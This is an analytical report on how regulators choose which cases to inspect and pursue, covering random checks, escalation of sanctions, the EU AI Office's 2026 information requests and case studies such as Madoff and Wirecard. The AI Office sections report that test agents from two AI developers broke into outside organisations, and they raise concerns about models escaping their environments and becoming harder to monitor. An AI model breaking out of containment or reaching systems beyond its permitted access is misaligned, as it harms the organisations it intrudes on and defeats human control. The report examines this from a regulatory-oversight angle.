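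The researchers propose correcting the data before feeding it into the software. In the example, the agency could divide the violations it finds in each industry by the number of inspections there. It would then see rates of 10 percent and 8 percent every year, however it had divided its inspectors. The correction works only while B still gets some inspections. It also assumes that inspectors choose companies at random within each industry. If they pick suspicious companies in A and go through B alphabetically, the two rates aren't comparable.

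Tax authorities face this problem. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, wants to audit people who owe money, but it also needs to know how much tax people evade overall. It has used separate kinds of audit for the two purposes. Henderson and colleagues, in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), used masked IRS audit records to test whether one selection method could do both. Their method brought in about as much revenue as alternatives that ignore the second purpose, while keeping the estimate of evasion unbiased. The estimate had more random error as a result, but the agency can choose how much error to accept in return for revenue.

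A smaller example shows how one set of checks can do both jobs. An agency supervises 1,000 companies. It gives each of the 100 that look risky a 30 percent chance of a check and each of the other 900 a 2 percent chance, so it expects to carry out 30 + 18 = 48 checks. Suppose it finds nine breaches among the risky companies and one among the others. To estimate how many companies in each group break the law, it divides the breaches found by the chance of a check. That gives about 9 ÷ 0.3 = 30 in the risky group and about 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 in the other. The total is 80 companies, or 8 percent, and most of them are in the group that looked safe. Dividing all ten breaches by the 48 checks would give 21 percent, a worse estimate because risky companies were more likely to be checked.

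The estimate is also imprecise, because finding one more breach in the safe-looking group would have raised it from 80 to 130. If the agency had excluded that group from checks, it could not have made any estimate for the group.

What an agency tries to maximise matters as much as its method. Elzayn and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it doesn't consider race when selecting audits. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low earners. In the researchers' simulations, choosing audits to avoid those that find nothing tended to lead to higher audit rates for Black claimants, while choosing them to find the most unpaid tax did not.

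An agency that wants to avoid checks that find nothing will choose small, easily proved violations. Conversable Economist gives the example of ten audits of people who earn more than $10 million a year. Nine find nothing, and the tenth brings in $500,000. The success rate is low, but the ten audits together may bring in far more than ten successful audits of low earners.

### What 30 random checks can show

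Suppose a national authority draws 30 AI systems at random from a register, checks them thoroughly and finds no breach. If a share p of all systems on a large register break the rules, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest breach rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

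For 30 clean checks, the approximation gives an upper limit of 10 percent and the exact formula gives 9.5 percent. On a register of 2,000 systems, about 190 could still be breaking the rules. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, the authority would need about 300 clean checks.

The next table shows the same 30 checks from the other side.

| True share of systems in breach | Chance that 30 random checks find at least one |
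|---|---|
| 1% | 26% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 79% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 20% | 99.9% |

Thirty checks are therefore good at revealing a widespread problem. If a tenth of recruitment systems lacked a required safeguard, the authority would almost certainly find out, even if no applicant had ever complained, but it would not learn the rate precisely. If 3 of the 30 systems were in breach, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. That result would justify a closer look at the sector, but it would not show whether recruitment is worse than credit scoring.

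A small number of random checks will probably miss a rare danger. If a single system among 2,000 causes most of the harm, 30 random checks have a 1.5 percent chance of including it. An authority worried about such a system needs informants, incident reports and its own analysis.

The calculation also assumes that a check always detects a breach. If the authority's tests miss half of all breaches, a breach rate of up to 19 percent is still plausible after a clean result. Many AI products also share an underlying model. If 30 chatbots all run on the same three models, the authority will learn a lot about how the companies set up their products by checking them, but little about models in general, because a fault in one model would show up in many products. A lottery can include only registered systems, so it misses companies that fail to register.

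### How large the random share should be

Together, these experiments help an agency estimate how much effect it would lose by choosing a share of its inspections at random, though none of them shows what that share should be. In Gujarat, a random inspection achieved a third as much as one the regulator had chosen. If an agency with the same ratio moved 20 percent of its inspections to a lottery, their total effect would fall to 80 + 20 ÷ 3 = 87 percent of what it was. If it moved 10 percent, the total would fall to 93 percent. The true loss is probably smaller, since an agency would give up its least promising targeted inspections first, and a tenth visit to the same dirty plant is unlikely to achieve as much as the first.

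The agency can also reduce the cost by choosing at random among likely offenders, as OSHA did, and giving everyone else a smaller chance of inspection. That chance should stay above zero, because Harrington's model depends on inspecting companies with good records, and so does any estimate of how many breaches an agency is missing.

The agency can set the number of checks by starting from the highest breach rate it would be willing to miss. If that is 5 percent, it needs about 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 checks. It could do 20 a year for three years if the market changes slowly. But AI products change fast, and results from three years ago may describe systems that no longer exist, so an AI authority would have to do most of its checks within a year.

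A new authority has more to gain from random checks than an old one. Gujarat's regulator chose plants better than chance because it already had some idea which ones were dirty, and OSHA's better rules drew on years of injury records from tens of thousands of workplaces. An authority that began enforcing the AI Act in 2026 has no comparable records. Its early guesses about which systems are dangerous may come from press coverage and from the products its staff happen to know. Choosing 20 percent of checks at random seems a reasonable place to start, which gives the 30 checks in the example above for an authority that can do 150 a year. The authority could lower that share once its targeted checks clearly find more serious breaches than its random ones. If they don't, its inspectors' choice of targets isn't adding much, and it should change how they choose while keeping the random share.

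### Few frontier developers, many deployers

So few companies develop the most capable models that choosing among them at random makes little sense. If the AI Office supervised 12 such providers and drew three a year, it would take four years on average to reach each one, and most would release several models in that time. The office would do better to examine every provider regularly and choose at random what to examine and when.

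For example, the Office could ask a provider to list the 20 safety tests behind its latest model and then repeat three of them, chosen at random. If the provider had misreported two of the 20 results, the Office would have a 28 percent chance of repeating at least one of those two. Over three models with the same number of false results, the chance rises to 63 percent. That may be enough to deter misreporting by a company that risks 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. If the Office caught a provider misreporting, it could repeat ten tests for the next model, which would raise the chance for that model to 76 percent. Harrington's idea of extra scrutiny suits these companies because they can't easily escape a bad record by starting again under a new name.

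This resembles the random repeat measurements in Gujarat, and it would be useful wherever developers choose and pay their own outside evaluators. The AI Act allows it for the most capable models. For other general-purpose models, the Office must request information before it can evaluate anything, so random checks of their providers would have to begin with requests for documents.

National authorities are closer to OSHA's position, with far more companies than they could visit. EU law requires them to select their checks by risk, so a lottery within risk groups is easier to justify than one across the whole market. An authority could give recruitment and credit-scoring systems a high chance of a check and customer-service chatbots a low one. It could still estimate the overall breach rate if it recorded each system's chance of being checked.

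Small countries may lack the capacity for even 30 thorough checks a year, but they can pool their checks with other countries. If each of the 27 member states checked 30 systems in the same way and found no breaches, each could rule out only a national breach rate above about 10 percent. If the same 810 checks were spread across countries in proportion to their numbers of systems, finding no breaches would rule out an EU-wide rate above 0.4 percent.

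## Choosing the response and deciding when to stop

When a check or a complaint reveals a probable breach, the agency has to decide how much effort to put into the case. A warning letter may take one official a few days, while a contested fine can take decades. The chip maker AMD complained to the European Commission about its rival Intel in 2000. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and in October 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed the annulment of that fine. Officials defending an old decision in court can't investigate new leads, so the agency has to keep reconsidering a case's priority for as long as it is open.

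### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed a rule for choosing the response, which they drew as a pyramid. The base is persuasion, and the layers above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the tip, loss of the licence. The agency starts at the base, moves up a layer if the company doesn't cooperate, and moves back down once it does. The layers get narrower because most cases should end near the base.

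The rule helps an agency that can't tell what kind of company it is dealing with. Some companies violate regulations by mistake and would correct the problem after a phone call. Others comply only if violations cost them more than compliance. Punishing everyone wastes staff time on the first kind and may make those companies hostile, while the second kind will ignore an agency that only persuades. If the agency starts gently and escalates, it can tell from each company's reaction which kind it faces.

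The penalties at the top of the pyramid matter even if the agency rarely uses them, because a calculating company gives in early only if it expects the penalties to keep rising. The middle layers matter too, because an agency that can only send letters or close a factory has a weak threat when companies know it will hardly ever close one. The pollution regulator in Gujarat was close to having only these two options.

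Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, argued that gradual escalation is too slow when a breach could cause a catastrophe, so an agency may have to start with severe measures. They also doubted that a company's attitude towards the regulator always explains its behaviour. A company may break a rule because it lacks the skill to comply, and a larger fine won't give it that skill. Escalation also requires repeated contact, but many agencies visit a small company only once in several years. Returning to milder measures can also be difficult, because a company that has been punished may no longer trust the agency.

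### When a mild first step works

A small calculation shows how much depends on the alternative. Suppose a warning letter takes half a staff-month, and if it works, the company stops the harmful conduct after three months. If it fails, the agency starts a formal case, which takes 20 staff-months and ends the conduct after another 24 months. With a 50 percent chance that the letter works, the averages are:

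| | Staff-months | Months of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Letter first | 0.5 + 50% × 20 = 10.5 | 3 + 50% × 24 = 15 |
| Formal case at once | 20 | 24 |

On average, the letter saves staff time if its chance of success is above 0.5 ÷ 20 = 2.5 percent, and it shortens the harm if that chance is above 3 ÷ 24 = 12.5 percent. Even a letter that usually fails can therefore be worth sending when the formal case is slow.

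The answer changes if the agency has an emergency power that stops the conduct within a month. Starting with the letter would then allow at least three months of harm instead of one, even if the letter works. An agency should use the emergency power straight away if the harm is severe or irreversible.

The calculation also assumes that the agency checks whether the company has stopped. Without that check, the agency can't tell whether a company has corrected the breach or only said so. The calculation also leaves out how other companies react. Companies that know a first breach leads only to a letter can break the rule until the letter arrives, much like the companies with good records in Harrington's model. An agency can reduce this problem by fining companies for first breaches that are deliberate or very harmful.

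### Reprimands for British public bodies

Britain's data-protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), favors the milder responses on the enforcement pyramid when a public body breaks the law. In June 2022 it began a two-year trial in which it mostly issued public reprimands and kept fines for the worst cases. Its head, John Edwards, argued that hospitals and councils have no shareholders to bear a fine. The money comes out of the budget for services, so the people whose data leaked may suffer again.

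The police in Northern Ireland received one of the exceptional fines. In 2023 they accidentally published a spreadsheet that identified all 9,483 of their officers and staff, many of whom had reason to fear attacks. The ICO fined them £750,000 and said the fine would have been £5.6 million without its policy for public bodies.

Edwards's argument against fines is convincing, but it doesn't show that reprimands work. A reprimand cannot compel a public body to change anything, so it relies on embarrassment. It probably works better on a government department that newspapers watch closely than on a small body whose reprimand nobody reads. The ICO has a stronger tool, the enforcement notice, which orders specific changes and costs the public nothing. If a public body ignores a reprimand, an enforcement notice is a better next step than a fine.

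After reviewing the trial in December 2024, the ICO kept the policy. It then consulted on which organisations the policy should cover and which breaches could still lead to a fine.

### Fewer and faster investigations

To save staff time, the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, announced in February 2024 that it would run fewer investigations, finish them sooner, and be quicker to close those with no prospect of a result. It also planned to name more of the companies it was investigating. Critics of that plan, most of which the FCA later dropped, pointed out that about two thirds of its investigations had ended without action.

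Some of those investigations will have cleared a company that had done nothing wrong. That is a useful result, but an expensive one if it takes years. The FCA cases that closed in 2023/24 had lasted 42 months on average. The FCA's case against Starling Bank over weak financial crime controls took only 14 months and ended in October 2024 with a £29 million fine.

Starling agreed to settle, which earned it a 30 percent discount and saved the FCA a dispute. The case would have taken longer if the company had fought every step. Pressure for speed can therefore have the same effect as Latvia's target for finished cases, and companies that refuse to settle may escape enforcement. The FCA can guard against this by comparing how long similar cases take, counting settled and contested ones separately.

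### When to drop or settle a case

When an agency decides whether to continue a case, it should count only the remaining work, because it can't recover staff time already spent. The marketplace case in the earlier example was worth €150 million if it succeeded, had a 40 percent chance of success and needed 40 staff-months. Suppose that after 30 staff-months the evidence proves weaker than expected and the chance falls to 20 percent. The case now has an expected value of €30 million. If ten staff-months of work remain, that is €3 million per staff-month, as good as the best of the other five cases, so the agency should finish it. If investigators now expect to need another 25 staff-months, the case is worth only €1.2 million per staff-month, and they would do more good working on the data broker case.

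An agency that always follows this rule gives companies a reason to make investigations expensive, for example by flooding investigators with documents. The agency may therefore be right to occasionally finish a case that no longer looks worthwhile on its own, so that companies can't rely on obstruction to end an investigation.

Officials can also lose the complainant's help. In 2020 the European Commission began investigating Apple's rules for apps that sell e-books and audiobooks, after a rival seller complained. It closed the investigation in December 2024 because the seller had withdrawn its complaint, but added that this did not mean Apple had complied with the law. If a practice harms many customers, one company's withdrawal is a poor reason to stop, though it may deprive the agency of its best evidence.

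A settlement can end harm sooner than a fine. The Commission opened its case about Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, and Google offered three sets of commitments in 2013 and 2014, which competitors considered inadequate. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. An early settlement would have changed Google's search results years sooner, but a weak one would have left much of the harm in place and given other companies no court ruling to follow. Before accepting commitments, an agency needs to know how it would detect a breach.

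### The AI Office's four steps

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models also form a sequence. The table draws on Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

| Step | What happens | If the provider resists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request for information | The provider sends documents and answers questions | The Commission can send a second request and fine a provider that still doesn't answer; false, incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to a fine |
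| 2. Model evaluation | The Office tests the model itself or has others test it | The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access |
| 3. Corrective measures | The provider has to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, usually after a structured dialogue in which it can offer commitments | The Commission can restrict the model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled |
| 4. Fine for breaking the Act | The Commission fines the provider for the breach itself | The provider can challenge the fine in court |

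The Office can act urgently on a dangerous model without taking each earlier step first, which answers part of Baldwin and Black's objection.

The conditions for starting with mild measures are fairly good, because the Office deals with the same few companies repeatedly and the maximum fines are large. It is harder to judge whether providers would believe the threat of a recall. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said on 11 September 2026 that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". But a recall would also hurt the many European businesses that build products on the leading models, so providers may doubt that the Commission would order one, while fines and narrower restrictions are more believable.

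A provider may also want to control its models but not know how. If an AI agent breaks out of a test because the provider misjudged what it could do, a fine gives the provider a reason to be careful but doesn't show it how to contain the agent. A specific corrective measure, such as disconnecting certain tests from the internet, would be more useful.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Office took the first step on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. The date is consistent with an interview published two days later, in which Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

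The requests had two parts, and the recipients differed.

| | Security questions | Copyright and transparency questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 companies |
| Why these companies | The capability of their models | They had not published the required summary of training data, or had not answered informal questions about copyright |
| Subjects | Protection against theft of the model, access for outside evaluators, handling of outside safety recommendations, monitoring of use after release | How the company complies with EU copyright rules |

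Virkkunen said the theft questions covered both cybersecurity and the physical protection of infrastructure, and that the thief could be a person or an AI. Mätzler found the requests less simple than their official title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He thinks the Office now expects providers to have worked out whether their models count as general-purpose and pose systemic risk, and to have written their documentation. He thinks it also expects them to have signed the code of practice, a voluntary rulebook for meeting the Act's duties, or to comply with the same points in another way.

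Some leading developers received no security questions in this round. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been talking very closely with certain providers in the preceding months. Cornelißen, citing the news agency Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports two speeches in which Virkkunen described the requests again. On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the world's most advanced models. One of their three topics was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. In Dublin on 14 October she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The speeches closely match the August interview, except that the possibility of a model escaping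 had become a more prominent concern. By then, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations during tests.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In Constantin's account, neither speech named a recipient. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that Virkkunen later gave some names in an interview with a group of European news agencies. She said the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not name. A headline in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) had already named the two American companies on 9 October.

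Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both companies over the break-ins. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

News reports date the first requests differently. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) appeared on 1 September, which has made them look a week younger than they are. Others mention October. The likeliest explanation is that there were two rounds:

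| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 August | The Office sends its first requests, on security and on copyright |
| Mid-September | The Commission has still not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one |
| Early October | Formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins |
| By 24 November | News that the Commission has asked both companies for more details |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings are in preparation |

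*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the October date to Bloomberg's sources. If that date is right, the Office sent these requests between 1 and 9 October, since the German headline appeared on the 9th. Two rounds would also explain why the Office asked for voluntary documents first. But the Commission has not published the dates, and one or both companies may also have received security questions in August.

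The November report may describe the October requests or a follow-up, since the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) doesn't give the date of the request. According to the Commission's spokesperson, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the break-ins, and the answers could help the Office decide what to test in other companies' models.

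Most recently, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission said only that it was "currently assessing the replies" to its requests. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Lawyers doubt the Act covers the break-ins, because both happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could treat the break-ins as failures to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission could spend years on a case and then lose on this point in court. It could instead accept binding commitments from the two companies on how they isolate their tests, which would reduce the danger sooner but leave the exemption unclear for every other developer.

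A good compromise would be to start with steps that don't depend on the exemption. The Office could ask how each company's risk assessment for its released models changed after the break-ins, and evaluate a model if the answer is unconvincing. Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have urged EU leaders to go further and support every enforcement step, up to fines and removal from the market. They also argue in their open letter that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs more capacity to verify those claims. This reliance on self-declaration is a good reason to move on to evaluations, even if the case for a fine is still weak.

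### How the Office appears to choose

The Office sent its copyright requests to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. It had tried informal questions first, broadly in line with the pyramid. This selection rule is clear and simple to apply because a missing summary is easy to spot, but it misses companies whose published summaries are false or misleading.

The Office chose which companies to send its security questions to based on the capability of their models, then left out some it was already talking to. This saves work if those companies have already given it the same information. But it may reward companies more for talking to the Office than for being safe, because a company could postpone a formal request by holding friendly meetings. The Office can also compare companies more easily if they all answer the same questions by the same deadline.

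Answers to formal requests are also more reliable, because a provider can be fined if they are misleading. That penalty probably doesn't apply to documents the provider volunteered. The Office could send every provider of a top model the same short request, and let those in close contact with it refer to documents they had already supplied. This would take little extra time, and those providers could then be fined for misleading answers.

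The Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions after their incidents became public. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but the Office learns nothing from it about developers that had similar incidents and failed to notice them.

Outsiders can't yet check most of these choices. The Commission has not published the questions, the deadlines, the full list of recipients or the number of companies that received the security questions. Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked in August whether the Commission had contacted them. The Commission also has not explained what was missing from the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied. Publishing some of this information could expose security measures or weaken an investigation. But the Office could now publish the number of recipients in each group, the criteria for choosing them and the share that answered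 on time without revealing any company's secrets.

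## How bad selection comes to light, and the safeguards against it

A company that an agency investigates by mistake will object. When the agency rejects a valid complaint, usually nobody notices, because the agency publishes no decision and the harm may take years to appear. Most of what outsiders know about bad selection comes from inquiries after a scandal.

Such inquiries start from a disaster and work back to the warnings, so they can't show how many similar warnings were worthless. The SEC gets more than 50,000 tips a year and would miss some good ones under any rule. But an inquiry can show how an agency sorted a warning and why it stopped pursuing it, which helps to tell whether selection or investigation failed. Selection fails when the agency has a good lead but doesn't open a case, or gives it hardly any staff. If the agency opens the case and misses the evidence, the investigation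 failed, and a better ranking would not have helped.

### Madoff and the SEC

Bernard Madoff, a New York broker, ran a huge Ponzi scheme until December 2008, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about him over 16 years. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Inspector General Report* (2009) quotes Kotz's conclusion that the complaints contained "more than ample information" to justify a thorough examination.

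The most detailed complaints came from Harry Markopolos, an analyst at another firm who had tried to reproduce Madoff's returns and decided they were impossible. The SEC's selection process failed on two of them. He wrote to the SEC's Boston office in 2000, and Kotz found no evidence that Boston passed the complaint to New York, where Madoff worked. Markopolos tried again in 2001. This time Boston forwarded the complaint, but the New York office decided within a day not to pursue it.

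In 2005 Markopolos sent a longer version of his complaint, with about 30 warning signs, and the SEC's New York office opened an investigation. Its staff caught Madoff contradicting himself, but they never checked his trades with an outside party such as a clearing house, which would have shown that the trades didn't exist. They closed the case after he agreed to register as an investment adviser. The main failure was in the investigation, but poor sorting of tips contributed. The staff distrusted Markopolos from the start because he was neither an employee nor an investor and might have wanted a reward. An informant's motive is a good reason to check a claim, and the staff could have checked this one by writing to an outside party.

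The SEC OIG's report (2009) found no evidence that an improper connection influenced the work of anyone who examined or investigated Madoff's firm, although many people suspected corruption. Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would therefore have done little good.

The SEC's offices also didn't know what other offices were doing. At one point, teams from Washington and New York were both examining Madoff, and they learned of each other from him. The SEC later built a central database for tips and set up an office to sort them, and in 2010 Congress created the reward programme for whistleblowers. A central database lets an analyst see that several people have named the same firm, but someone still has to read each new complaint more carefully because of the earlier ones.

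### Wirecard and BaFin

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. Critics had questioned its accounting for years, and from January 2019 the Financial Times published evidence of forged contracts at its Singapore office.

BaFin, the German financial regulator, treated these reports mainly as possible market manipulation. It suspected short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, of working with journalists to spread false stories. In February 2019 it banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint that named two of the newspaper's journalists. The same profit motive that gives short sellers a reason to spread bad news also gives them a reason to look for real fraud. BaFin made the same mistake about motives as the SEC had with Markopolos, and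 went further by acting against the informants.

The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a small private body, had the first responsibility for checking the accounts. In its 2020 peer review, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) criticised the failure to select Wirecard's reports for examination from 2016 to 2018, despite the public allegations. BaFin asked FREP for an examination in February 2019, but FREP had not finished it when Wirecard collapsed 16 months later. The investigation also failed in its quality. ESMA found that the examiners had been too trusting and had not properly addressed the allegations from the press and whistleblowers.

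BaFin and FREP disagreed about which of them should act on suspected fraud, and confidentiality rules limited what they could tell each other. A 2021 law ended FREP's role and gave BaFin sole responsibility, with stronger powers to search for evidence. BaFin also got a new president and stricter limits on share trading by its staff. The AI Act divides responsibility in a similar way. If a faulty recruitment program runs on a faulty general-purpose model, for instance, the national authority and the AI Office could each expect the other to act.

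### London Capital & Finance and the FCA

London Capital & Finance (LCF) collapsed in January 2019 after raising about £237 million from some 11,600 people by selling minibonds, which are loans to a company in return for high interest. The FCA had authorised LCF to advise companies, but LCF did little of this work. It needed no authorisation to issue its own minibonds, but it used the FCA's name in its advertisements to reassure buyers.

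The government asked Elizabeth Gloster, a former appeal judge, to investigate the FCA's role. According to her 2020 report, people rang the FCA's telephone desk to ask whether LCF was genuine or to report a suspected fraud. Some staff reassured them that the firm was authorised, and many did not pass the allegations on because minibonds were outside the FCA's remit. A financial adviser had also sent a written warning in 2015. Another team repeatedly made LCF correct misleading advertisements but treated each one as a separate, minor matter.

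This was almost entirely a failure of selection, since the warnings rarely reached anyone who could open a case. The FCA was responsible for possible fraud by an authorised firm, whichever product the firm used. The rule seemed reasonable for a single call only because an agency can't investigate every unregulated product. The FCA didn't stop the advertisements until December 2018, after its staff had looked at the company as a whole.

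The FCA accepted Gloster's recommendations, retrained its telephone staff and banned the mass marketing of speculative minibonds to ordinary investors. The government compensated most of the bondholders for 80 percent of their investment, up to £68,000 each.

### The Afghan data leak and the ICO

In February 2022 someone at Britain's Ministry of Defence emailed a spreadsheet that was meant to contain details of about 150 people. Hidden data brought the total to some 33,000 lines about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. Part of the file later appeared online. *How Exposed?* (Erdos, 2025) estimates that the leak put almost 100,000 people at risk, including the applicants' relatives.

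The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023 and told the ICO two days later that something serious had happened, but gave no details. In September the ministry obtained a court order that kept the leak secret. On 5 December a deputy commissioner decided that the ICO was not in a position to investigate independently, and on 26 June 2024 he decided that it did not need to take further action. The ICO made no record of either decision at the time. It wrote an account of them only after the court order ended in July 2025.

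The ICO's *Explaining our approach to the MoD data breach* (2025) reports that the regulator asked what it alone could add and what other work an investigation would displace. It had already fined the ministry £350,000 for an earlier leak of Afghans' email addresses and published guidance on hidden data in spreadsheets. Few of its staff had the necessary security clearance. The ministry was also spending large amounts of public money on protecting the people affected.

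As the OECD argues, agencies should ask what other work a case would displace, but the ICO had little evidence to answer that question. Hersey (2025) reports in *UK's ICO made no calculations in decision not to enforce* that the ICO had not calculated the resources involved. It also assumed that the leak was a one-off. A freedom of information request later revealed 49 data breaches at the same unit in four years, seven of them serious enough to report to the ICO. An investigation could have uncovered that pattern.

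Instead, the ICO held occasional meetings with the ministry and suggested questions for the ministry's own review. The Independent reported that John Edwards, then the information commissioner, told MPs the ICO was relying on officials' "honesty". Secrecy made an investigation harder but did not rule it out, because the court order let the ICO take any private steps it considered appropriate.

The decision not to fine the ministry is defensible, for the reasons Edwards gave for his general policy on public bodies. Deciding against an investigation before knowing whether similar leaks had happened is harder to justify, and the lack of records is the least defensible part. Erdos is a strong critic of the ICO, but on this point he relies on its own memorandum.

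Little had changed by late 2026. Edwards admitted in a letter to MPs, *2022 Ministry of Defence Data Breach* (ICO, 2025), that the ICO had not followed its usual approach, and said it might revisit the decision. MPs questioned him that October. The Defence Committee later criticised the ministry for weak accountability and "inadequate challenge", according to Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026). Edwards had resigned by then (Muncaster, *Information Commissioner Resigns After Workplace Investigation*, 2026).

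Erdos counts 43 ICO investigations under Britain's version of the GDPR in 2024/25, 85 percent fewer than the year before. They led to two fines and no enforcement notices, while Germany and Spain each issued more than 250 fines. In June 2026, critics threatened to sue over the ICO's new way of sorting complaints, which they compared to a "digital bin", according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

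### The dispute over Ireland's speed

An agency can also neglect a case after opening it. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads any case that involves several countries. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Complaints about the legal basis for Meta's targeted advertising arrived on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the DPC finished the two main cases at the end of 2022 with fines of €390 million. It had proposed no more than €36 million, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, required it to increase the fines.

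The DPC replied that campaigners' counts were misleading and that cases against wealthy companies take time because they must survive appeals. It also said that it had issued two thirds of GDPR fines across Europe in 2022, by value. This is a strong answer to the charge that it never acts, but a weaker answer to the charge of leniency, because other authorities had pushed some of those fines up. In 2023 it fined Meta a record €1.2 billion only because the Board had required a fine.

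The European Data Protection Board told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) to open a new investigation into Meta's use of sensitive data, and the DPC sued to keep control of its own caseload. The EU's General Court ruled for the Board in January 2025. Other authorities can therefore use the Board to make a lead authority investigate something it left out, a stronger safeguard than most agencies face.

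Delay is hard to challenge because an agency can always say that it is still working on a case. Before the ECN+ reform, Cyprus's competition authority could move a low-priority complaint down the queue but could not reject it, according to Brook and Cseres in *Priority Setting as the Blind Spot of Administrative Law Enforcement*. To the complainant, a delayed complaint may look the same as a rejected one. Following an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission has since 2023 asked data-protection authorities for regular updates on their large cross-border cases, which should make old cases with no recent steps easy to spot.

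### Which controls agencies have

Brook and Cseres studied the 27 national competition authorities of the EU, the British authority and the European Commission. They judge case selection by effectiveness, efficiency, independence, transparency and accountability, and argue that no authority can maximise all five at once. For example, an authority that publishes reasons for every refusal to pursue a case is more accountable but has less time for investigations.

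They divide selection into seven parts: the public agenda, the legal power to choose, the practical ability to choose, the procedure, the criteria for individual cases, the choice of enforcement tool, and a later assessment of the results. Their data end in December 2020, before most countries had applied the ECN+ Directive.

| Control | Share of authorities |
|---|---|
| Written criteria for individual cases, set by the authority or by others | 76% |
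| An agenda of priority sectors or practices | 48% |
| An agenda adopted after public consultation | 17% |
| Any later assessment of how well they set priorities | 21% |

Few authorities use the last control, although it is the most likely to reveal mistakes. Some of the assessments were informal and unpublished, and others were only a short passage in an annual report.

The researchers also group the authorities into four models, ranging from those with wide freedom to choose cases and firm controls to those that must investigate everything. They place the Commission among the authorities with wide freedom and few controls. The AI Office is part of the Commission and has similar freedom over general-purpose models, so it probably belongs there too. The framework helps find missing controls, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes each control prevents. The four scandals offer some rough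 evidence on that.

| Safeguard | Where it might have helped | Where it probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | LCF: outsiders could have objected to the rule for unregulated products | Madoff: the complaints met any sensible criteria |
| Written reasons at the time | Afghan leak: the ICO would have had to explain why it thought the leak was a one-off | Wirecard: BaFin had reasons, but they were wrong |
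| Second official | Madoff in 2001: New York refused the complaint in a day | Afghan leak: the commissioner heard of the decisions and did not object |
| Court review | None of the four clearly | Afghan leak: the victims didn't know about it |
| Outside audit | Wirecard: an auditor could have noticed the gap between BaFin and FREP | Madoff in 2006: the case was open, and the staff missed the evidence |
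| Later study of declined leads | LCF: the warnings continued for three years | Any case where the harm comes at once |

### Reasons, courts and second opinions

Writing down the reason for each decision takes the least work of these safeguards, and most of the others depend on it. A judge, an auditor or a new manager can't assess a decision if nobody recorded why the agency made it. Two sentences may be enough for a weak complaint, but a serious one needs a note of the alleged harm, what the official checked and what would justify reopening the case.

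When an agency tells complainants why it declined their complaints, they learn what evidence to send next time, which improves later leads. However, the OECD, citing Van Rompuy's 2022 study of how the European Commission handles low-priority complaints, notes a risk that people may stop complaining once they expect a refusal. An agency could reduce that risk by inviting people to send information even if it is unlikely to lead to a case, and by explaining that several weak reports about one company can add up to a strong lead.

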